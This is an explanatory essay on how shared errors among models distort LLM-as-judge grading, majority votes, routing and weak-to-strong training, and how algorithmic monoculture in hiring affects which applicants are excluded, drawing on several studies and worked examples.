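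Researchers and companies often use a language model, called a judge, to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the judge sees the question and the answer but no answer key. A judge that has learned that the capital is Canberra will probably reject the answer. A judge that has also learned "Sydney" will approve it, and will then reject "Canberra" when a better model gives it. A judge that has learned "Melbourne" will correctly reject "Sydney", even though its own answer is also wrong.

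Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this on HELM. They took the most accurate model from each company and used its multiple-choice answers as the answer key for every other model. A model's score under such a judge differs from its true accuracy by

(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong)

The invented figures below show how this works for a judge with 80% accuracy on 100 four-option questions:

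| Model's true accuracy | Errors | Joint errors | Same wrong answer | Model right, judge wrong | Judged accuracy |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | independent | 8 | 2.7 | 12 | 51% |
| 60% | shared | 15 | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 90% | independent | 2 | 0.7 | 18 | 73% |
| 90% | shared | 8 | 6 | 12 | 84% |

Kim and colleagues found the pattern in the "shared" rows. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially some from its own company, and underrated models more accurate than itself. The overrating is a clear sign of shared errors, because if errors were independent and wrong answers were random, a judge on a four-option test would overrate only models with less than 25% accuracy.

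The scores in the "shared" rows are closer to the truth than those in the "independent" rows, but shared errors distort comparisons between models. Of the two models with 60% accuracy, the one that shares the judge's errors scores 13 points higher. The judge's scores also put the weak and strong models that share its errors 20 points apart, when the real gap is 30. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers.

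Their judges, though, only answered the same questions and never read a response. A judge that reads another model's reasoning might notice a mistake it would have made on its own, or it might accept a wrong answer because the argument is persuasive.

### Do judges favor models like themselves?

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their options. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

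On average, the share of a model's answers that a judge approved had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's similarity to that judge. Much of this could reflect accuracy, since better models should get higher scores and also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure whether the more similar of two equally accurate models tends to score higher. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges. The Llama estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60.

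Their regressions give a better idea of the size of the effect. When the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a model with a CAPA 0.1 higher got about 4.7 percentage points more approval, roughly the effect of being 4.5 points more accurate. When the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the same difference in CAPA came with 11.5 points more approval, about the effect of being 22 points more accurate.

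In one example that looks especially unfair, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from its own family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

But those accuracies come from a multiple-choice test, in which the models did not write out their reasoning as they did before giving written answers. Goel and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well on written answers, so the small Qwen model may have deserved a higher score than its 41% accuracy suggests.

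The same problem affects the partial correlations, because they hold multiple-choice accuracy fixed while the judges graded written answers. Five of the nine judges were Qwen or Gemma models. If models in those families wrote better answers than their multiple-choice scores predicted, even a fair judge would seem to favor its own family. Goel and colleagues also graded the written answers separately, using five judges that could see the correct option. Holding those grades fixed, instead of multiple-choice accuracy, would be a better test.

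Those grades also showed that the judges approved too many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B was good at spotting weak models' mistakes but approved more wrong answers from strong models. This could be because the judge and the strong models make the same mistakes, or because strong models make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. To show that similarity causes the approval, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

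### Why a panel of judges may not help

Some judges approve nearly everything, whether or not they would make the same mistake themselves. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges recognized more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. A majority vote among several judges helped only marginally.

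That failure could occur even if the judges' mistakes were independent, so it isn't evidence that they made the same ones. Suppose three independent judges each catch 25% of wrong outputs. At least two of them will catch the same wrong output only about 16% of the time, so a majority vote does worse than a single judge. If one objection were enough to reject an output, the panel would catch 58% of the wrong ones. It would also reject nearly 12% of the correct ones if each judge approves 96% of those. AICET proposes a rule of this kind, in which a minority of judges can veto an output.

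Stronger evidence of a shared error comes from *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), in which three models diagnosed why school students had made mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions. On 100 items, Cohen's kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but only 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the labels that human raters had agreed on. Judging the diagnoses by the models' agreement alone would have overstated their reliability.

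The human labels were uncertain too, since the two raters had a kappa of roughly 0.59 before settling their differences. The models therefore matched the final labels about as well as one rater matched the other. The models agreed more with each other, which shows that they interpreted the sessions in a similar way. Where they differed from the human labels, some of their readings may be reasonable.

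A panel can also contain fewer separate opinions than it has members. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had four main judges identify the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. All four chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, but two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than with the rest. The panel amounted to two groups, one of which tended to place the failure early and the other late, so a pooled verdict would depend on how many judges came from each group. Some of the disagreement between the groups was noise, since GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 usually changed their answers when asked again.

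### Learning from a model that errs differently

Models also grade or label examples that other models learn from. In weak-to-strong training, a smaller, less capable model labels examples and a larger model learns from the labels. Researchers use this as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The student benefits when the teacher correctly labels questions the student would have got wrong. Suppose the student is right on 75 of 100 questions and the teacher on 79. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the teacher corrects only four of the student's mistakes. If their errors are independent, the teacher corrects about 20 but also mislabels about 16 questions that the student had right. The student gains only if it learns more from the corrections than from the new mistakes.

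Goel and colleagues tested this with four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. They used all 12 pairs on each of 15 language tasks, for 180 training runs in all. They first trained the teacher on half of the training examples, using the correct labels. The teacher then labeled the other half, and they trained the student on those labels.

On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. Students gained more when they had been less similar to their teachers beforehand. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues held the accuracy gap between teacher and student fixed.

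A second version of each student, trained on correct labels, served as a comparison to test whether students had learned things the teacher knew and they didn't. On test questions that this comparison version got wrong and the teacher got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time. On questions that both the comparison version and the teacher got wrong, it was right about 12% of the time. Some knowledge therefore passed from the weaker teacher to the stronger student.

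The correlation is much weaker evidence about how to choose a teacher. Goel and colleagues note that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so the −0.85 mainly reflects differences between the 15 tasks. On an easy task, both models may be confident and mostly right, which can raise CAPA and leaves the student little room to improve. Holding the accuracy gap fixed doesn't remove that effect, because two models can have the same gap on an easy task and a hard one. Goel and colleagues also left out some weaker teachers whose labels had made students worse on some tasks, so it isn't enough for a teacher to make different mistakes from the student if it makes too many.

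### What a vote can gain

Suppose three models each have 80% accuracy and the majority answer wins. If their errors are independent, at least two are right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the three models make identical errors, the vote has 80% accuracy, the same as one model.

Real models fall in between. Suppose all three models give the same wrong answer to 10 out of 100 questions, and each model independently misses 10 of the remaining 90. Each still has 80% accuracy. The majority vote is wrong on those 10 shared questions and about 3 others, so its accuracy is about 87%. Adding more models of this kind would bring the vote's accuracy closer to 90% but never above it. Five models with 80% accuracy and fully independent errors would reach 94%.

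The accuracy of a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers match. When one model is right and two are wrong, the wrong models outvote the right one only if they give the same answer. If their answers differ, the vote is a three-way tie, and picking one at random is right a third of the time. With independent errors and random choices among three wrong options, breaking ties this way raises the accuracy of the three-model vote from 89.6% to about 91.7%.

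A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. If one model has 95% accuracy, two have 80%, and all errors are independent, the majority is right 94.4% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. Errors shared by the two weaker models would make this happen more often.

### The ceiling on choosing an answer

Voting, routers and cascades are all ways of choosing among several models' answers. A router is a program that decides which model should answer each question. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a more expensive one takes over if the first answer looks doubtful. All three methods return an answer that one of the models gave.

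If every model is wrong on K of N questions, all the available answers to those K questions are wrong, so any such method fails on at least K questions. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − K/N, or one minus the all-wrong rate. The most it can add to the best single model is

best model's error rate − all-wrong rate

The limit doesn't apply to a method that writes a new answer, for example by combining correct steps from two failed solutions.

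In the audited results of *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*, each of the 330 MATH-500 problems was solved by at least one of the 67 models, so choosing a correct model for every problem would have scored 100%. But the best single model already scored 98.8%, which leaves only 1.2 points, or four problems, to gain. After allowing for sampling error, and for having picked the best of 67 models from the same data, Chen can't rule out a gain of up to 4.8 points.

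Chen concludes that the main obstacle to combining today's models is knowing which one to trust on each question. The ceiling assumes that someone always picks a right answer if any model gives one. A large pool of random guessers would have a ceiling of almost 100% on a four-option test, but nobody could tell from the guesses which ones were right.

Chen's two small pools of three equally accurate models, described earlier, also show that a pool with a higher ceiling can do much worse in a majority vote. In the first pool, the three models never all missed the same question, so the ceiling was 100%. But on three of the four questions, two models were wrong, so a majority vote scores 25% if each question has two options. In the second pool, all three models missed the same question, which lowered the ceiling to 75%. On each of the other three questions, only one model was wrong, so the vote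 reached that ceiling.

Routing has a similar difficulty. Suppose model X is right on 90 of 100 questions and model Y on 80, and that Y is right on 5 of the 10 that X misses. A perfect router would get 95 right. But Y is wrong on 15 questions that X gets right, and switching to Y on any of those loses a correct answer. A router that switches on three of the 5 and three of the 15 gains nothing. To beat X alone, it has to switch on a share of the 5 that is more than three times its share of the 15.

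In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding tested a cascade of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A cheaper model passed a question to a more expensive one when its repeated answers disagreed.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Always the smallest model (nano) | 30% |
| Always the middle model (mini) | 40% |
| Always the full GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Cascade | 30–36% |
| Random routing | 30–34% |
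| Perfect routing | 44% |

The cascade was slightly better than random but worse than always using the middle model. It sent the hardest questions to the full GPT-4.1, which cost more and wasn't more accurate on this test. Ding labels these results as GPQA, but they match the models' average accuracy over GPQA and AIME much better, so they probably cover both.

Choosing by confidence can work better with other models. *SLM-MUX* (2025) describes a method that uses confidence scores to pick among small models' answers. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the method beat several alternatives, including debate between models. It depends on the models having complementary strengths, such as one being better at algebra and another at geometry, because a model that is weaker at everything adds nothing.

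Choosing among models' answers is much easier when there is a reliable way to check them. If tests can show which of several programs works, someone can run them all and keep one that passes. According to *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), extra answers give a checker more candidates, but without a checker they mostly reinforce shared misconceptions.

### When does agreement mean that an answer is right?

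When two models agree, the chance that they are right depends on how often they are both right and how often they give the same wrong answer. The hypothetical models A and B from the discussion of measures, each 80% accurate, agree on 80 of 100 questions and are wrong on 8 of those, so the answers they agree on are right 90% of the time. If they made independent errors and picked wrong options at random, the figure would be 98%.

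Ding measured agreement mainly between repeated answers from the same model. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers from a model to each of their assigned questions. They used the three GPT-4.1 versions on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, and AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In total, they collected 265,000 answers to 394 different questions.

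Ding defines "self-consistency" as the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt style and test, answers with higher self-consistency were more often right. But the rank correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

The next table shows what this meant on GPQA for someone who trusted an answer when at least 80% of the samples agreed on it. The last column is calculated from the others and is approximate.

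| Model | Wrong overall | Share with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but its high agreement was a poor sign of correctness. Trusting only its high-agreement answers would have reduced its error rate from 52% to 48%. On the same questions, the same rule would have reduced mini's error rate from 48% to 36%.

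Some of the self-consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of them, and mini on 35%. A model can therefore choose the same letter 50 times because of its position in the list.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 questions (48% to 63%). It gave the same wrong answer as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 questions, and as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10, so at least a third of the answers each of those pairs agreed on were marked wrong. GPT-4.1 was wrong about half the time overall, so its answer was more trustworthy when another company's model agreed with it, but still far from certain. All four models were marked wrong on six questions, and the answer key may be faulty for some of those.

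The 48% error rate shouldn't be applied to newer models, because a model that gets 95% of questions right will have far fewer wrong answers at any level of agreement. Ding's contributors also didn't record the exact model versions, and *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cautions that some patterns in the data may come from differences between their prompts. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and a recorded version from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more often than mini did, although both had 48% accuracy.

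Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers had settled used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. The extra samples would have made the majority answer look better supported without making it correct more often.

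## Does error agreement amount to monoculture?

Researchers use the word "monoculture" to claim that different models behave alike, that many users depend on one model, or that every system fails the same people or cases. Error agreement is evidence for only the first of these claims.

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied dependence on one model, which is measured by counting that model's customers. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) instead uses "monoculture" for the broadly similar output of large models trained on much of the internet. The third claim is called outcome homogenization, which Bommasani and colleagues introduced in 2022 as a possible result of monoculture.

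The first two meanings have been confused from the start. Kleinberg and Raghavan open their paper with the common worry that people's choices will become homogeneous, then define monoculture as reliance on a shared algorithm. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) quotes the worry as if it were their definition.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows why the third claim needs its own measurement. Three companies consider the same ten strong candidates, and each wrongly rejects two, an error rate of 20%. If they all reject the same two, those two candidates are left with no company that wants them. If each company rejects a different two, six candidates lose one chance each, and all ten still have at least two companies that want them.

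Error agreement has some bearing on this third claim, since models that never fail on the same cases can't all fail the same person. But pairwise agreement doesn't determine how often a whole group fails together, as Chen's two pools of three models showed. Jo and colleagues found that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear when the analyst chooses a different null model, so even the claim that different models behave alike depends on that choice.

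### Why a shared ranking can hurt employers and help applicants

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm model, a shared algorithm can harm employers because the firm that hires second loses the benefit of a fresh assessment. Their proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a firm's own evaluator. If the rival already uses the algorithm, the firm does better with its own evaluator. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the extra accuracy eventually makes up exactly for the lost independence, and the firm has no preference between the algorithm and its own evaluator.

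At that point, the firm would still gain if its rival went back to a less accurate evaluator, because the rival would more often leave a good candidate behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. But if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, using it is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. This proves that a loss can occur, but the loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, which found no grave risk in the hiring market it models, leaves open how large the loss is in other models of monoculture.

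*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the theory to many firms and to applicants who choose between offers. Each firm sees an estimate of an applicant's value, which is the true value plus some error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same estimate, while under polyculture their errors are independent. Each firm sets its cutoff for offers at the level that just fills its jobs.

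If 25 firms with 500 jobs between them use the same score to choose among 1,000 equally good applicants, all 25 make offers to the 500 with the highest scores. Each of those 500 can then take the job they like best.

If the scores are independent, every applicant has 25 chances to clear a bar, so a bar that half of the applicants clear would produce far too many offers. Each firm has to raise its bar until only about 2.7% of applicants clear it. In both cases 500 people get a job and 500 don't, but with independent scores, those who get an offer get about 1.4 on average and have little choice between firms.

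Applicants who find work can therefore gain from monoculture, while employers lose. Under monoculture, a single score that is too low by chance can keep a strong applicant out of every firm. If firms score applicants independently, an applicant needs only one score above the hiring threshold. When applicants differ in ability, the highest of many scores separates strong applicants from weak ones much better than a single score does, as long as very large errors are rare enough. Peng and Garg prove that with many firms, almost everyone hired under polyculture is among the best applicants.

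Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture doesn't increase exclusion because the number of jobs is fixed. In their smallest example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If the firms share a random ranking, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm has its own random ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, also one third. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job if each firm ranks a different person first.

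They take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent algorithms together provide more information than one equally good algorithm, although a single system that combined them all could do at least as well, if it could be built.

The argument about exclusion is convincing for jobs, but it only works when the number of places is fixed. It doesn't apply to speech recognition, for example, because if every product fails to understand a particular person, nobody else gets that person's place. The argument also depends on giving little weight to who gets an interview compared with who gets hired. Hedden and Raghavan defend this by arguing that an interview is often of little use without a job.

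### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with language models and real résumés. They started with about 53,000 job postings from Upwork, a site for freelance work, and about 32,000 résumés. After grouping similar texts, they chose three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. They took 20 résumés and 10 job descriptions from each field, for a total of 60 résumés and 30 jobs. Pairing every résumé with every job gave the 1,800 pairings in the résumé test described earlier, and the simulation reused the 20 models' ratings from that test. The researchers rated some pairings by hand, covering 30 of the résumés and 15 of the jobs.

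They then simulated hiring in five settings:

- All firms use the same model, picked at random.
- Each firm uses a random model from one company.
- Each firm uses one of five recent models, each from a different company: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Nova Pro, the October 2024 Claude Sonnet or GPT-4o mini.
- Each firm uses a random model from the full set of 20.
- Each firm ranks the applicants at random, without a model.

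In the first test, every firm had the same job description and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews, and if all firms shared one ranking, 75% would get none. When the firms used varied models, about 20% got none. This share was somewhat higher when the models came from one company or were all recent, but the differences were small compared with the increase when all firms used the same model.

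The gap between 20% and 0.3% doesn't measure the effect of shared mistakes alone. The 0.3% describes firms that don't read the résumés, and firms that read them should often agree about who is unsuitable. Two thirds of the résumés came from outside the field of the advertised job. Kim and colleagues note that some exclusion may be acceptable if some applicants are clearly a poor fit.

The models could produce the entire 20% exclusion rate without sharing any mistakes. This would happen if 12 of the 60 applicants were plainly unsuitable, every model correctly kept them out of its top quarter, and the models chose independently among the other 48. After 20 firms, almost all of the 48 would have an interview and the 12 would not. Perfect models would do even worse on this measure, excluding 75% of applicants, because they would all produce the same correct ranking. A more informative figure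 would be the share of applicants with high human ratings who got no interview.

In the other tests, each firm had one job to fill, and firms and applicants chose each other, as in Peng and Garg's theory. There were 60 applicants for 30 jobs, so half of the applicants went unhired in every setting. Kim and colleagues averaged the results over 1,500 simulated markets.

The researchers used the résumés and jobs they had rated by hand to measure whether firms hired the best people. Among the settings with language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one. This is good evidence that variety helps, because the shared model and the varied models came from the same set of 20 and were equally accurate on average. But firms did best of all with the five recent models. These were more alike than a random selection, but their higher accuracy more than made up for the lost variety.

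The simulation had no setting in which every firm used the most accurate model. It therefore doesn't show whether a firm that already has the best model would gain by switching to a slightly worse one that its rivals don't use.

When all firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they ranked higher on average, as the theory predicts. This average excludes the half of applicants who found no job. The result also depends on applicants' preferences, which were random in the main test. When Llama 3.1 405B set the preferences instead, applicants competed more for the same jobs and got worse matches overall, and a mix of models no longer gave them a clear advantage over random hiring.

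Applying to more firms helped much less when the firms shared a model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if all firms used the same model. Monoculture thus reduces the advantage of people with the time and money to apply everywhere, but it also means that someone with an undeserved low score gains little by applying to other firms.

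### Do shared components produce shared failures?

Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They divided the fraction of people whom every system failed by the fraction expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that every system fails the same person no more often than independent failures would predict.

The clearest test varied only the training records. On data about German loans, for example, one model predicted whether a loan was a good risk and another whether it was for a large amount. The two models learned either from exactly the same records or from different records drawn from the same collection. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often, though in some tests this difference vanished or reversed.

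Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. The researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, systems trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than systems adapted from CLIP, a pretrained image model. The researchers suggest that the systems trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the one photograph collection, while CLIP had also been trained on a far larger and more varied one.

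In language tasks, the number of shared parameters was a poor predictor of shared failure. One method of adapting a model left 99.92% of its parameters unchanged, yet it produced about as much shared failure as a method that retrained every parameter. Shared components can cause shared failures, but knowing which components models share isn't enough to predict how many failures they will share.

Toups and colleagues looked at commercial products instead. They used the results of an audit that ran from 2020 to 2022 and covered eleven datasets in three areas: facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of written text. Each area had three competing systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than independent systems would. Three of the datasets show the range of error rates:

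| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DIGIT (spoken commands) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB (facial emotions) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| WAIMAI (text sentiment) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improvements to one product rarely fixed these shared failures. When a system improved, both competitors had also been wrong on 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but on only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's system corrected 303 errors on the WAIMAI data between 2020 and 2021, all on cases that at least one competitor had already got right.

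Hard cases and wrong labels would also produce this pattern, as on the leaderboards. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one observer may be easy for another. They had no trouble labeling the sample faces that all three systems got wrong. That is a reasonable defense of the baseline, but facial emotions are open to interpretation, and a few examples can't establish how many of the labels are right. The study also didn't vary the systems' components, so it can't identify what caused the shared failures it found.

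In the most direct test with language models, *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) found less exclusion than the word "monoculture" suggests. They compared 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They weighed monoculture against the opposite worry, multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person very different results. If multiplicity is common, a person's outcome depends on which model an employer or a bank happened to buy.

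They found some support for both. The models were measurably similar, but people rarely got a bad result from all of them with no way to avoid it. This is compatible with the 20% in Kim and colleagues' simulation, because exclusion depends heavily on how selective each decision-maker is. Firms that interview only a quarter of applicants must reject the other three quarters, however good they are.

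### Evidence from a real hiring vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of the same people applying to different employers, which the earlier studies lacked. The data came from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. Between December 2018 and December 2022, its models assessed 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers. These are not language models, so the results are evidence about monoculture in hiring and not about error agreement between chatbots.

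The models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected that share independently, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, and about 0.02% of people who applied for ten would have been rejected for all ten. The observed figures were 10% and 4%.

This is partly because applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so different employers' models used the same results. In addition, 42 models were each used by more than one company. But some of the excess may be justified, as in the résumé simulation, because people differ in how well they suit these jobs. The researchers had no independent measure of that suitability.

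Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to relying on a single vendor.

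This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues wrote the fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the good reasons for companies to reject the same person. Real applicants vary much more, so their rejections would be correlated even if every employer used its own recruiters.

The researchers also picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 of its models. Only 939 applicants got results, because the company's systems had changed. Even the least successful of them was recommended by 52 models. Models from one vendor can therefore disagree a good deal, in this case partly because pymetrics trains each client's model on at least 50 of that client's own employees.

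Few people can apply for 495 jobs, though. In a more realistic simulation, people chose among jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### What benchmark agreement leaves out

Benchmark comparisons weight every model equally, but employers use some models more than others. Suppose two models each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, with independent errors. If 90% of employers use the first model and 10% use the second, there is an 8.4% chance that two employers picked at random will both wrongly reject a given good applicant. If the market is instead evenly divided between two models with the same error rate that share half their errors, the chance is 7.5%. The second pair has much higher error agreement on a benchmark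 but produces fewer shared rejections, because neither model dominates the market. Real markets can be very concentrated. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

Benchmarks also usually give every model the same instructions, while employers can write their own. Gorecki and Hardt found that changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. But Kim and colleagues found that two different prompts for rating résumés produced strongly correlated ratings, so rewording alone may not give an applicant a real second chance. Different job descriptions, cutoffs and company records could matter more. Direct evidence is scarce because hiring companies rarely release their data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and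 systemic rejection* that vendors are now building tools from language models and agents, with effects that are still largely unclear.

Human review could prevent a model's error from affecting a person's outcome, but only if the reviewer sees the error. A recruiter who reads only the applications that a model recommends can screen out unsuitable applicants but won't see the good ones the model rejected. The pymetrics data don't show how hiring managers used the recommendations, although the researchers think a rejection by the model was very likely final.

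Human reviewers may also share mistakes with each other. When Toups and colleagues compared diagnoses of skin conditions from photographs, board-certified dermatologists were all right or all wrong more often than the models were. The models, unlike the dermatologists, became more uniform on images of darker skin. A dermatologist who checks a model's diagnosis helps most on images where the two tend to make different mistakes, and finding those images requires comparing people and models on the same cases.
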